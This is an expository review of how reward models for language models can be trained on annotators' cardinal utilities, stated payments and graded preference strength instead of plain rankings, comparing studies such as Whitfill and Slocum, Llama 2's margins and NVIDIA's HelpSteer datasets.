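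| Average of | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 65 | 63 | 57.5 | A |
| Standardised scores | −0.08 | 0.16 | −0.08 | B |
| Scores rescaled to the references | 0.525 | 0.625 | 0.650 | C |

All three methods preserve each annotator's order and the relative sizes of the gaps between their numbers. They differ only in how much Ben's points count relative to Ana's. One of his points is worth one of hers in the raw average, 2.5 after standardising and five after rescaling.

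Whether to rescale Ben's scores or average them raw depends on why they are so close together, which is impossible to tell from the scores alone. Rescaling is correct if he cares as much as Ana but uses the scale cautiously. But if he thinks even the worst answer would do little harm, the raw average is correct, and rescaling multiplies a mild preference by five.

Standardised scores also depend on which answers an annotator saw. If Ana judges only greetings and Ben judges only medical emergencies, standardising gives both sets of scores the same spread, so a slightly awkward greeting can count as much as a dangerous mistake. Developers can reduce this problem by assigning prompts at random and calculating one standard deviation for each annotator across all their prompts. They should not standardise each prompt separately, because the 2020 paper proves that normalising within each decision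 can produce circular recommendations, with A over B, B over C and C over A.

### Agreement on the best and worst

Researchers usually compare text-writing systems by averaging several annotators' ratings of each system's output. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, argue that using a common scale doesn't guarantee a meaningful average, because on a scale from 0 to 100, one annotator may use only 0 to 10 and another only 90 to 100.

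They extend a result from Boutilier's *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility* (2003), which concerns decisions for someone whose utilities are uncertain. A computer can average an action's expected utility over all the utility functions the person might have, but the result depends on the scale chosen for each function. Boutilier's solution requires all the functions to have the same best and worst outcomes, and the same utilities for those two outcomes. Ana's and Ben's scores meet the first condition, but meet the second only after the developer rescales them.

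Ethayarajh and Jurafsky think developers can satisfy these conditions for tasks such as translation by showing annotators a correct and an incorrect version. A story or an open-ended conversation has no single best version, so they conclude that averaging ratings can't work for these tasks. This goes a little too far, because Boutilier proved only that the conditions are sufficient, not necessary. Any two outcomes that each have the same utility for every annotator would fix the scale, even if neither was the best or the worst.

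It is harder to know whether two people really give an outcome the same utility. A developer can tell both annotators to put the worst reference outcome at 0 and the best at 1, but the gap between those outcomes may still matter more to one annotator than to the other. Health researchers assume the gap matters equally to everyone when they put death at 0 and perfect health at 1, including to a parent of small children and a 95-year-old who feels ready to die.

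Philosophers and economists disagree about whether this assumption is right. Amartya Sen objected in 1970 that other rules look just as fair as equalising everyone's best and worst outcomes, such as putting the worst option at 0 and making the utilities of all the options add up to 1. Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that equalising the best and worst outcomes is the only way to compare utilities that represent strength of preference. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* tentatively favours equalising the variance, as standardising does, on the grounds that this most plausibly gives everyone "equal say".

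Giving annotators equal influence makes sense if they are like voters. But it means that someone who thinks all the answers are about equally good has as much influence as someone who thinks one of them could kill someone. A developer who collects utilities to find out which mistakes matter most may not want that.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also recommend continuous scales, because rounding can change which system has the higher average. Suppose an annotator rounds every utility up to the next whole number. System X always writes text worth 2.1, while system Y writes text worth 2.0 half the time and 3.0 the other half. Y is better on average, by 2.5 to 2.1, but X gets the higher average rating, by 3.0 to 2.5.

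One proposal for open-ended tasks is to have annotators read samples from two systems and estimate the probability that they would prefer one to the other. In a test on stories written by humans and by versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, this method recovered all five of the preferences the researchers expected, while averaging five-point ratings recovered two. Probabilities are easy to average because 70% means the same thing whoever gives it, but they don't measure how strongly an annotator prefers one system to the other.

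### Money as a common unit

Whitfill and Slocum chose willingness to pay partly because money gives all annotators a familiar scale. But a dollar means more to a poorer annotator. Suppose Ana and Ben think a piece of dangerous advice is equally bad, but a dollar matters four times as much to Ben. If Ana would pay $20 to avoid the advice, Ben would pay only $5. Averaging their payments would then give Ana's opinions four times as much weight as Ben's on every prompt.

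Dividing each annotator's payments by their standard deviation, as Whitfill and Slocum do, removes this effect. If a dollar has utility m to an annotator, the payment for an improvement worth Δu is w = Δu/m. Then

w / SD(w) = (Δu/m) / (SD(Δu)/m) = Δu / SD(Δu)

and m cancels out, provided it stays the same across the amounts involved. But the result is just a standardised utility gap. The division has also removed any real difference in how much the two annotators care, which was the reason for wanting a common unit.

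Whitfill and Slocum justify the division with a proof that multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which model is best. That holds for one person's rewards, but dividing Ana's payments by one number and Ben's by another changes their relative influence, and so may change which model is best. Whitfill and Slocum avoid the question of fairness between people by treating all the feedback as evidence of what the model's developer prefers. On this view, differences between annotators are calibration errors rather than real differences in what people value. This works better for judging whether an answer is clear than for judging whether a longer life is worth a painful treatment.

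They suggest future work could ask annotators to pay out of a fixed budget. If everyone had 100 tokens to spend on the same prompts, differences in wealth would matter much less. But everyone who spent the full budget would have the same total, so an annotator who cared a lot about every prompt couldn't show it.

### Experts with the same reference paintings

People may use a scale differently even after training and with reference examples. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three genres, to judge 150 works on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. The specialists first studied reference paintings for each level of a 1 to 5 scale, which they could reopen at any time. They then rated every painting in their genre and, after a two-day break, compared 612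 pairs of the same paintings.

Even so, the specialists' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores that were 1s or 5s ranged from 10% to 81%. Some of this variation may reflect real differences between the paintings, because specialists in different genres rated different ones. But each genre included good, medium and poor works, so the paintings alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference in extreme scores. In a raw average, a specialist who gives mostly 1s and 5s has much more influence than one who gives mostly 2s, 3s and 4s.

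The specialists agreed more when they compared paintings than when they rated them.

| Agreement among the five specialists | Comparisons | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of their full rankings (Kendall's W, where 1 is identical) | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| Agreement on single pairs (Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance) | 0.373 | 0.306 |
| Pairs on which all five agreed | 42.4% | 28.7% |

The first row exaggerates the advantage of comparisons. For each quality, a specialist rated a painting once but judged it in about 24 comparisons, and more data makes a ranking steadier. The comparisons took about 108 hours and the ratings about seven. The other two rows are fairer because Zhao and colleagues converted the ratings into wins and ties on the same pairs. Comparisons still did better, though the specialists already knew the paintings when they made them. Personal habits still affected the comparisons,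 since some specialists never called a tie and one called a tie about a quarter of the time.

Zhao and colleagues then used the comparisons to order the paintings, and placed that order on the 1-to-5 scale using a few anchor paintings whose ratings the specialists had largely agreed on. Two formulas produced almost identical scores, but both used the same anchors, so their agreement doesn't show that the anchors were in the right place on the scale. A chatbot developer could copy the method by looking for anchor answers that annotators score alike, including some in the middle of the scale.

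### Rankings and the Borda count

Rankings remove differences in how people use numbers, but a reward model still has to turn conflicting rankings into one score for each answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that standard training with the Bradley-Terry model orders the answers by the Borda count, a voting rule. Their proof covers any "hidden context", which is anything that affects people's choices but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the annotator was.

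An answer's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to another answer. Suppose three annotators rank the answers in the order A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A.

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Answer B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Answer C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B comes first, although a majority prefers A to each of the others. Without C, A would have beaten B by 60% to 40%. The developer's choice of which answers to compare can therefore change the winner, even if the developer only adds an answer that nobody likes best.

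Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by Borda count because it adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted wins match its actual wins. An answer with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every rival, so the answer with the most wins gets the highest score. This assumes that data is plentiful and that every pair is equally likely to be compared, which real datasets only approximate.

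The same rankings can come from very different utilities. Suppose the three annotators who prefer A give it 1.0 and B 0.9, while the other two give B 1.0 and A 0. B then has the higher average utility, 0.94 to 0.60. But if the first three give B only 0.1 and the other two give A 0.8, A has the higher average, 0.92 to 0.46. A reward model trained on the rankings puts B first in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

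The Borda count gives the right order when the differences between annotators act like random noise that is equally large for every answer. It can go wrong when an answer matters a lot to a minority. In the researchers' example, a college-admissions chatbot learns from users who are mostly well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Suppose including the information lowers utility by 0.01 for each of the 80% who don't need it and raises it by 0.50 for each of the other 20%. Average utility rises by 0.092, but the answer with the information loses four out of five comparisons to the answer without it. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that giving less weight to extreme preferences can also be a safeguard, since it may be dangerous to cater to the few people with the most extreme views.

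Annotators can also manipulate a Borda count. If the three who prefer A falsely rank B last, A stays at 60%, C rises to 50% and B falls to 40%, so A wins. Averaged utilities are easier to manipulate, because an annotator can enter 0 for the rival answer. Hired annotators seldom have a reason to do this, but users of a public chatbot might if they want to change its politics.

Giving annotators different instructions can have the same effect as using different annotators. Siththaranjan and colleagues used an Anthropic dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained on the harmlessness data scored the harmful answer higher than a safe one for 4% of these prompts, compared with 25% for a model trained on both kinds of data.

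They then trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer. The range is wide when the feedback conflicts, so the developer can see where people disagree. Judging answers by the bottom of the range reduced the 25% to 13% in the best version, while accuracy at recognising helpful answers fell only from 68% to 66%. Using the low end favours caution, which suits harmful requests but would not have helped the students who needed the grants.

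### Patients, professionals and the public

The result also depends on whom the developer asks. *Obstetrical outcome valuations by patients, professionals, and laypersons* compared how 24 women who had recently had a complicated pregnancy, 30 obstetric professionals and 27 laypeople valued the same descriptions of a birth and its consequences for mother and baby. For the time trade-off, participants said how much of the mother's life they would give up for both her and the baby to be in full health. The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in the values came from each source.

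| Source of variation | Rating scale | Time trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Baby's outcome | 52.9% | 47.5% |
| Mother's outcome and other features of the birth | 11.9% | 0.6% |
| Group's overall level | 5.6% | 0.7% |
| Differences between groups in the weight given to the outcomes | 1.2% | 14.2% |
| Individuals within a group | 8.1% | 4.8% |
| Age and sex | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Unexplained | 17.2% | 32.9% |

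The researchers attribute 15.0% of the variation on the rating scale and 19.6% in the time trade-off to the respondent's group, but these figures include differences between individuals in the same group. Without those differences, the group explains about 7% of the variation on the rating scale and 15% in the time trade-off. The published percentages for the time trade-off add up to slightly more than 100%.

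On the rating scale, the groups differed mainly in how high they scored everything. This does little harm in training because it leaves the gaps between scores unchanged. In the time trade-off, the groups differed mainly in how much the baby's outcome mattered, which changes the gaps and could change a model's advice.

Which group took a baby's death most seriously depended on the method. In the time trade-off, a death lowered the value by 0.69 for patients, 0.62 for professionals and 0.62 for laypeople. On the rating scale, it lowered the value by 0.29, 0.31 and 0.37 respectively, so patients had the smallest loss instead of the largest. The groups were small, and the laypeople were on average more than 20 years older than the patients, so the differences between groups may not reflect experience of a difficult pregnancy.

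The groups also gave different scores to the same best and worst descriptions. On the rating scale, laypeople gave the best an average of 0.96 and the worst 0.13, while patients gave them 0.92 and 0.05. Rescaling each group's scores so that the worst description is 0 and the best is 1 would turn a layperson's 0.50 into 0.45 and a patient's 0.50 into 0.52.

The researchers cite a recommendation to use the public's values for decisions about society, such as which treatments to fund, and patients' values for treatment guidelines and individual decisions. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that advises one person should preferably use that person's own values, or otherwise the values of people in the same situation. Professionals would still be best at estimating how likely each outcome is and describing what it involves.

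Professionals don't all share the same values either. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026), 25 US physicians considered 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against their will. Agreement was low (kappa 0.244), and in 24 of the dilemmas neither option got more than 70% of the votes. The researchers chose dilemmas that would divide people, so these results don't measure how often doctors disagree in ordinary practice.

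They also tested 12 language models, most of which gave the same recommendation nearly every time, even where the physicians were split. Training on an average can have this effect. If 55% of annotators slightly prefer one of two options and 45% slightly prefer the other, the first gets the higher average score, and a model that maximises the score will always recommend it.

### Different values or different readings

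Two annotators may disagree about an answer because they have different values or because they expect it to have different consequences. In the chest-pain case, suppose Ana gives "wait and see" a utility of 0.90 and Ben gives it 0.30. If both accept the doctor's utilities for waiting, 1.00 with reflux and 0.20 with a heart attack, then Ana must think the probability of a heart attack is 12.5%, and Ben must think it is 87.5%. Averaging their utilities to 0.60 would then amount to guessing that the probability is 50%, not to finding a compromise between their values.

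The physicians' dilemmas raise the same difficulty. Chandak and colleagues inferred how much weight physicians gave to a patient's autonomy, the patient's benefit, avoiding harm and justice, using a formula in which the log-odds of choosing an option are a weighted sum of the values it promotes or violates. Autonomy received 43.7% of the physicians' combined weight. But that figure depends on the labels for which values each option affects, and when eight physicians labelled the options again, pairs of them agreed only 59% of the time. Most of the disagreements (83%) were about whether a value was involved at all. A physician who votes to hold the psychiatric patient may care less about autonomy, or may think the patient is too ill to make an autonomous choice.

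The new labels also changed the language models' apparent priorities, although the models' recommendations stayed the same. Only six of the 12 models kept the same top value. The ranking of the models by distance from the physicians was more stable, so comparisons between decision makers seem safer than claims about any one decision maker's top value.

The obstetric researchers couldn't settle whether their groups held different values. They suggest that patients read the descriptions in light of their own pregnancies, but also argue that their careful explanations made misreading unlikely.

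A developer can often separate disagreements about what will happen from disagreements about values by asking annotators first what they think will happen to the user, then how they value outcomes described in full. If Ana and Ben agree on the value of waiting with reflux and of waiting with a heart attack, a doctor's estimate of the probability should replace both of their guesses. If they still disagree about a fully described outcome by more than each one's own answers vary when asked again, they probably differ in their values or in how they use the scale. Shared reference outcomes can help with differences in how they use the scale. If their values differ, the developer has to decide whose should count, and should keep each annotator's scores separate so that others can see what a different decision would have produced.

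## Training a reward model on the numbers

Utilities take more effort to collect than rankings, so they are worth collecting only if they lead to better models. Whitfill and Slocum make the strongest case that utilities do. They prove that rankings can lack the information needed to pick the better of two models. They also trained language models on people's stated payments to test whether the extra information helps in practice.

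### Two models that each win on one prompt

Suppose two developers can choose only between two models. Model A gives the correct dose of a medicine but writes a clumsy cover letter. Model B writes a polished letter but gives a dangerous dose. One developer runs a health service. The other sells a writing tool, and a pharmacist checks its rare medical answers before customers see them. The figures below are illustrative.

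| | Gain from the correct dose | Gain from the polished letter | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health service | 100 | 1 | A |
| Writing tool | 1 | 5 | B |

The proof has three steps:

1. Both developers prefer the correct dose to the dangerous one and the polished letter to the clumsy one, so their annotators record exactly the same rankings.
2. A training method that uses only rankings therefore gets the same input from both developers, and gives them the same model.
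3. If that model is A, it is the wrong one for the writing tool. If it is B, it is the wrong one for the health service.

Ranking the same answers a million more times would not help, and picking a model at random would fail each developer half the time. A developer could give medical prompts more weight in training, but choosing that weight is itself a cardinal judgement.

The proof assumes that no available model gets both prompts right. To see whether real training involves such trade-offs, Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out comparisons through one training run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the comparisons ended with a higher loss than at the start. So training improved results on some prompts at the expense of others, although a larger or better-trained model might have avoided this.

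The proof also doesn't show how often rankings pick the wrong model, or how much worse that model is. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) addresses the second question for models that serve many different users. It divides the average utility of the best possible model by that of the trained model. If the best model would give users an average utility of 0.90 and the trained one gives them 0.60, this ratio, called the distortion, is 1.5.

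### Why Bradley-Terry scores don't fill the gap

The numbers from a reward model trained on rankings reflect how consistently annotators prefer one response to another, not how much better it is. If nearly everyone prefers the correct dose from one model and the polished letter from the other, each model leads by about the same amount on one prompt. The two models then tie overall, although the first is clearly better for the health service and the second for the writing tool.

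*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) points out that a reward model that sees each pair only once has to infer how strong a preference is by generalising from other comparisons. After seeing many questions about doses, it may learn that people nearly always prefer the correct dose, but it still won't learn how much harm a wrong one does.

Whitfill and Slocum add a weaker argument. They expected payments to follow a logistic distribution if the Bradley-Terry model were right, but found that real payments clustered more tightly and had fewer extreme values. However, the model makes an assumption about the random error in people's choices, not about the true gaps between answers. Those gaps could have any distribution, depending on which answers the developer chose to compare.

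### The loss for payments

To train on payments, Whitfill and Slocum replace the Bradley-Terry loss with a squared error. If a labeler would pay w to get the better answer instead of the worse one, the loss is

(r(better) − r(worse) − w)²

If the payment is $70, a reward model has a loss of 100 whether it puts the answers 60 or 80 points apart. In Bradley-Terry training, by contrast, the loss on any single comparison keeps falling as the gap grows.

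When several people value the same pair, the gap with the lowest total loss is their average payment. Payments of $2, $4 and $9 give a gap of 5. A single typing mistake can therefore change the target a lot. If four people enter $50 and a fifth mistakenly enters $500, the target rises from 50 to 140.

Only the differences in utility between answers to the same prompt matter. Adding ten points to every answer about medicine doesn't change which model is best, since every model answers the same medical questions. Annotators therefore only have to say how much improving a greeting or a diagnosis is worth, not whether a good greeting is better than a poor diagnosis.

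Whitfill and Slocum prove that this method finds the best available model if the data cover every prompt and answer, each dollar matters equally, and every payment exactly matches the difference in utility. The method's practical value depends on how well it works when payments contain errors.

Their experiments mostly use a variant without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common way to train a language model straight from comparisons. It treats the change in an answer's probability during training as the answer's score:

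score = β × ln(new probability / original probability)

Here β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Cardinal DPO, the payment version, uses the same scores but makes the gaps between them match the payments.

### The 25,000 payments

Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 judgements on pairs of answers from two public sources: Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness, and Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. They hired five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers experienced in this work, for about $15 an hour. Naming a payment added only 6% to 10% to the labelers' time, so time is not a serious objection to the method.

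The published examples look sensible. An answer listing common data structures got a high value, 6.34, when the alternative was only the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". The slightly better of two explanations of "nuclear family" got 0.13.

But the dataset gives little evidence about reliability. Only one labeler judged each training item, so there are no two payments to compare for the same item. On a small separate set, labelers agreed about 67% of the time. The labelers earned bonuses for agreeing with one another, which may have encouraged them to take care, but also to guess what the others would say. The paper's quality checks didn't include asking a labeler about the same item twice, so it's unclear whether the person who entered 6.34 would have entered 3 a week later.

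Some of the numbers are judgements relative to a reference improvement. The rest are hypothetical payments, which have the problems that earlier research found with stated prices.

Whitfill and Slocum also checked how well each kind of training predicted payments for pairs that the models had not seen. The squared error was 55.9% lower after training on payments than after training on rankings. Some improvement is expected, because only the model trained on payments had learned to predict them. Even if payments varied at random around $2, a model could reduce its error by predicting about $2 for every pair, without learning which improvements matter more. The researchers matched the overall spread of the payments to that of Bradley-Terry scores, which makes the comparison fairer. Rescaling the ranking model's scores to fit the payments as closely as possible before measuring its error would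 make it fairer still.

### Choosing between two models

The first experiment is close to the situation in the proof. Whitfill and Slocum took two models that differed on only three prompts, few enough that a labeler could say which model they preferred overall. Labelers also ranked the answers to each prompt and gave their payments. Training then adjusted one number, how often a mixture of the two models answered like the first. A method succeeded if it put more weight on the model the labeler preferred.

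Training on payments succeeded in 90.3% of 401 trials and training on rankings in 83.3%. The methods disagreed in only 48 trials, where the payment method succeeded 91.7% of the time and the ranking method 33.3%. These percentages add up to more than 100% because both methods succeed when the labeler has no preference, which implies 12 such ties. In the other 36 trials, the payment method succeeded 32 times and the ranking method four times.

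This is good evidence that people's payments contain information their rankings lack, but weaker evidence that the payments measure what matters. If the same labeler supplied the payments and the verdict, as the description suggests, they could have chosen a model by adding up their own payments. Someone who gives $10 to one improvement and $2 and $1 to the other two can easily see which model has the higher total, even if the $10 was a poor estimate.

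The researchers also tried several ways of organising the labeling and expanded the one whose pilot looked promising. If the 401 trials include the pilot, the result probably overstates the benefit, because the researchers would have dropped a version that had done badly by chance.

### Simulated annotators

In the second experiment, a reward model replaced the annotators. It scored pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a large public dataset. One language model was trained on the exact difference between the two scores, and another only on which score was higher. Both started from the same version of Mistral-7B, a small open model. The reward model then scored new answers that the two trained models wrote.

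Training on exact differences raised the average score 50% more than training on rankings did, and it did better after 2,000 steps than rankings did after more than 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that cardinal data would still be better if a developer could collect only a tenth as much of it. Their figures support a fraction closer to a seventh, and only for perfect labels. The simulated annotator's labels were always consistent, and the experiment also used its scores to measure success. The results show how valuable accurate utilities could be, but the experiment didn't test whether people can supply them.

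As expected, training on differences helped most on pairs whose scores were far apart. The two methods did about equally well on pairs with similar scores.

### Real payments, real training

The third experiment used the same training procedure with the labelers' payments. Most of the tests below measure how often the trained model gave the better of two answers a higher score. For two of these tests, Anthropic's AI model Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged whether the better answer was better in substance or in style, and how important each difference was.

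| Test | Trained on rankings | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Scores the preferred answer higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

This is roughly what the theory predicts. Payments barely changed how many pairs the model got right, but the model did better on the pairs that mattered more and worse on style. Scores on knowledge tests such as MMLU hardly changed, as one would expect if payments alter a model's priorities and not its abilities.

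However, most of these differences are small, and guessing would get 50% on the first test. Arena-Hard is a set of 500 difficult prompts from real users, so win rates of 3.8% and 5.9% are about 19 and 30 wins. The difference of 2.1 percentage points has a margin of error of roughly 2.7 points, so it could easily be chance. The style result may also rest on very few pairs, since 66.7% and 55.6% match six and five out of nine.

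The benefit of training on payments depends heavily on β. At a β of 0.01, the payment-trained model gave the preferred answer a higher score 65.0% of the time, compared with 50.0% for the model trained on rankings. At 0.25, both did so only 34.0% of the time, much worse than guessing. Across three values of β and three versions of this test, the payment-trained model did better eight times and tied once. That consistency is encouraging, but the size of the benefit varies too much to give a developer a usable estimate. Both models were also small and very weak by current standards.

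### Random error and shared bias

Some errors in the payments will cancel out during training, and others won't. Suppose annotators give an outcome utilities that scatter around the right value with a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale. If their errors are independent, the average of n annotators has a standard deviation of

20 / √n

If each annotator's independent error is typically 20 points, the average of five annotators' answers has a typical error of about 9 points. If something in the question also makes everyone answer 10 points too low, the typical total error with n annotators is the square root of 10² + 20²/n.

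| Annotators | Random error only | With a shared bias of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 22.4 |
| 5 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| 25 | 4.0 | 10.8 |
| 400 | 1.0 | 10.0 |

In the chest-pain case, a needless trip to hospital has a utility of 0.95. If a hundred doctors all tend to record 0.85, perhaps because the form describes the trip as an ordeal, their average will be very close to 0.85. Hiring more doctors would reduce the random error in that average but not the bias. The harm H rises from 0.05 to 0.15, and the threshold for sending someone to hospital moves from 6.7% to 17.6%. The AI then tells a user with a 10% chance of a heart attack to wait, even though 10% is above the correct threshold.

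Random error can be a problem here too. The harm of a needless trip is only 5 points, so an average with an error of 9 points is too imprecise to measure it well. Getting the error down to 1 point would take 400 annotators, and few developers would pay for that. Asking a smaller group a more precise question about this one outcome would make more sense.

Some shared biases are harmless. The best model stays the same if everyone exaggerates every payment by the same percentage, or scores both answers to a prompt 10 points too low. Shared biases do harm when they change some gaps between answers by a larger percentage than others, as a reluctance to name very large sums or a habit of overvaluing long answers would.

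A reward model can average out some random error even when each item has only one label, because it learns from many similar items. Whitfill and Slocum could have collected their 25,000 judgements on 5,000 pairs, with five annotators per pair. Using more pairs gave them a wider range of prompts but left them unable to measure the error. A developer could cover many prompts and still measure the error by collecting one annotator's judgement on most pairs and five annotators' judgements on a random sample.

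Training also tends to reinforce answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose a reward model scores ten equally good answers with independent errors of 9 points. The answer with the highest score will look about 14 points better than it is, on average, because it had the largest upward error. A bias shared by annotators has a more systematic effect. If they overvalue length, the language model can raise its score on almost every prompt by writing more.

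### Margins in Llama 2 and Llama 3

Developers have collected rough measures of preference strength for years. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta gathered more than a million comparisons in which annotators called their chosen answer significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. The last option also covered being unsure. Meta then added a margin m to the usual loss:

loss = ln(1 + e^−(gap − m))

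Here the gap is the better answer's score minus the worse one's. If the gap is 2 and there is no margin, the loss is 0.13, so training does little to widen the gap. With a margin of 3, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores further apart.

Meta found that the margin could improve its helpfulness reward model, especially on pairs that were clearly different. The model was also more accurate when annotators reported a stronger preference. It picked the answer they preferred in 80.7% of the pairs they had called significantly different in helpfulness, but in only 54.7% of the pairs they had called negligibly different or were unsure about.

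Meta dropped the margin a year later. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the improvements diminished as the data grew, which is a reason to doubt that a margin helps much when comparisons are plentiful. This doesn't refute the case for utilities, because four verbal categories are a crude measure of how much an answer matters.

### NVIDIA's preference-strength datasets

The chipmaker NVIDIA has published the largest recent experiments. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators rate each of two answers from 1 to 5, then say whether one was slightly better, better or much better than the other. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still had a consistent preference 45.5% of the time, so the comparisons captured differences that the five-point scale missed.

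Both kinds of feedback covered the same answers, so the researchers could compare ways of training on them. They measured the results with RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score.

| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Which answer is better | 91.5 |
| With a margin for strength | 91.5 |
| With the loss multiplied by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, by squared error | 93.0 |
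| Ratings first, then the multiplied loss | 93.7 |

Multiplying the loss by 1, 2 or 3 has much the same effect as showing the model the stronger preferences two or three times. This lets strong preferences outweigh weaker ones when the model can't satisfy every annotator, which is what Whitfill and Slocum want. But a wrong dose can count for at most three times as much as a slightly clumsy sentence. That limit is too low for the chest-pain case, where one mistake is 14 times as bad as the other.

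Ratings did slightly better than any method that used only comparisons, as they did in Kreutzer and colleagues' translation experiment. Combining both kinds of feedback worked best, but the differences are small.

Annotators' raw agreement on the direction and strength of preferences was only moderate (kappa 0.489). The researchers then kept the three most similar judgements of each pair and removed the 10% of pairs where even these were far apart. They also left out the 22% with no overall preference. Together, these steps raised agreement to 0.878. This filtering may well produce cleaner training data, but removing disagreement is bound to raise the figure, so 0.489 is the better guide to what annotators can supply.

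Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40,476 comparisons for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset over four times as large as the previous one. The more than 6,400 annotators included specialists in science and programming. Agreement after similar filtering was 0.890.

Annotators hired through different companies used the strength scale differently. Those from Scale AI, who judged general, scientific and programming questions, most often called one answer "better". Those from Translated, who judged answers in other languages, gave more hedged ratings. The researchers suggest that the companies may have trained their annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. If training was the cause, multiplying the loss by strength gives programming comparisons more weight than French ones without good reason.

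Recent reward models use these data. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a reward model that reasons in writing about two answers, then scores each for helpfulness from 1 to 5 and compares them on a scale from 1 to 6, where the ends mean that one answer is much better. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses a similar reward model, also trained with the HelpSteer3 method. Neither model is trained on utilities in the strict sense, because nothing establishes that the steps on these scales are equal.

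### Stated strength against agreement

Kaufmann and colleagues directly tested whether annotators' own statements of preference strength help train a reward model, and the result was disappointing. They used MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each comparison and said whether their preference was slight or clear. The researchers compared each person's answers only with that person's other answers, rather than assigning numbers to "slight" and "clear". If an annotator had a clear preference on one pair of responses and a slight preference on another, the reward model was trained to put a larger gap in reward between the responses in the first pair. This avoids assuming that one person's "clear" means the same as another's.

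Stated strength raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the test, by 0.6 percentage points over ordinary Bradley-Terry training. With 30 training runs per method, the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.414). Using agreement among the four annotators as the measure of strength raised accuracy by 3.0 points and needed about 30% fewer comparisons to match ordinary training. Using the time people took to answer didn't help.

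Kaufmann and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak result: people report strength imprecisely, and too few comparisons had different strength labels to learn from. A third possibility is that RewardBench 2 is the wrong benchmark for this purpose. It tests whether a model can predict choices, and agreement shows which choices are predictable, but neither measures how much a choice matters.

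Instructions can cause the same confusion. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) asks a judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which of two preferences is stronger, which is easier than giving a number. The instructions defined a strong preference as one where the chosen answer is clearly better. By that definition, preferring a poem about a dog to one about a cat is a strong preference if the user asked for a dog, even though the choice matters very little.

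### Learning where "slightly better" ends

Developers chose the margins and multipliers above by hand. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sets them through training instead. It divides the possible gaps between two scores into bands. For example, a gap below 0.5 might mean that the answers are about equal, and a gap from 0.5 to 1.2 that one is slightly better. Training adjusts the scores and the edges of the bands together to make the annotators' actual replies as probable as possible, so "much better" doesn't have to be exactly three times "slightly better".

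The researchers trained three small language models on each of the two NVIDIA datasets and tested them on two benchmarks. The best version of their method scored highest overall in 7 of the 12 combinations, and hand-chosen numbers scored highest in 4. Learning the bands therefore seems to help somewhat, but not reliably.

It did much better at predicting strength itself. On 448 new pairs, it predicted the exact level on the seven-level scale 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. When the researchers fitted bands to the older methods after training, the best of them scored 16.1% and 48.7%.

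They also compared one model with another trained by the ordinary Bradley-Terry method, which ignores preference strength. Wrong rankings on RewardBench fell from 433 to 282. This is the most favourable result for graded preferences in any of these studies, but it comes from a single pair of models. The average size of the errors fell by 87%, but this figure is hard to interpret because the new method includes a penalty that keeps all its scores small, and a model with smaller scores will make smaller errors.

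The bands still aren't utilities because their unit, as in the Bradley-Terry model, comes from how consistently annotators answer. If annotators reliably call a spelling correction "much better", it will produce a large gap in reward.

Afsharrad and colleagues also tested the method on damaged labels, moving each label up or down one level at random. This hardly affected the benchmark results, and they conclude that the learned bands absorb systematic bias, but random moves test only for random error. A one-level move also never reverses which answer is preferred, so a benchmark that checks only which answer is better would not show most of the damage. The method can probably absorb one kind of shared bias, in which everyone says "much better" too readily, but it can't detect that everyone overvalues long answers.

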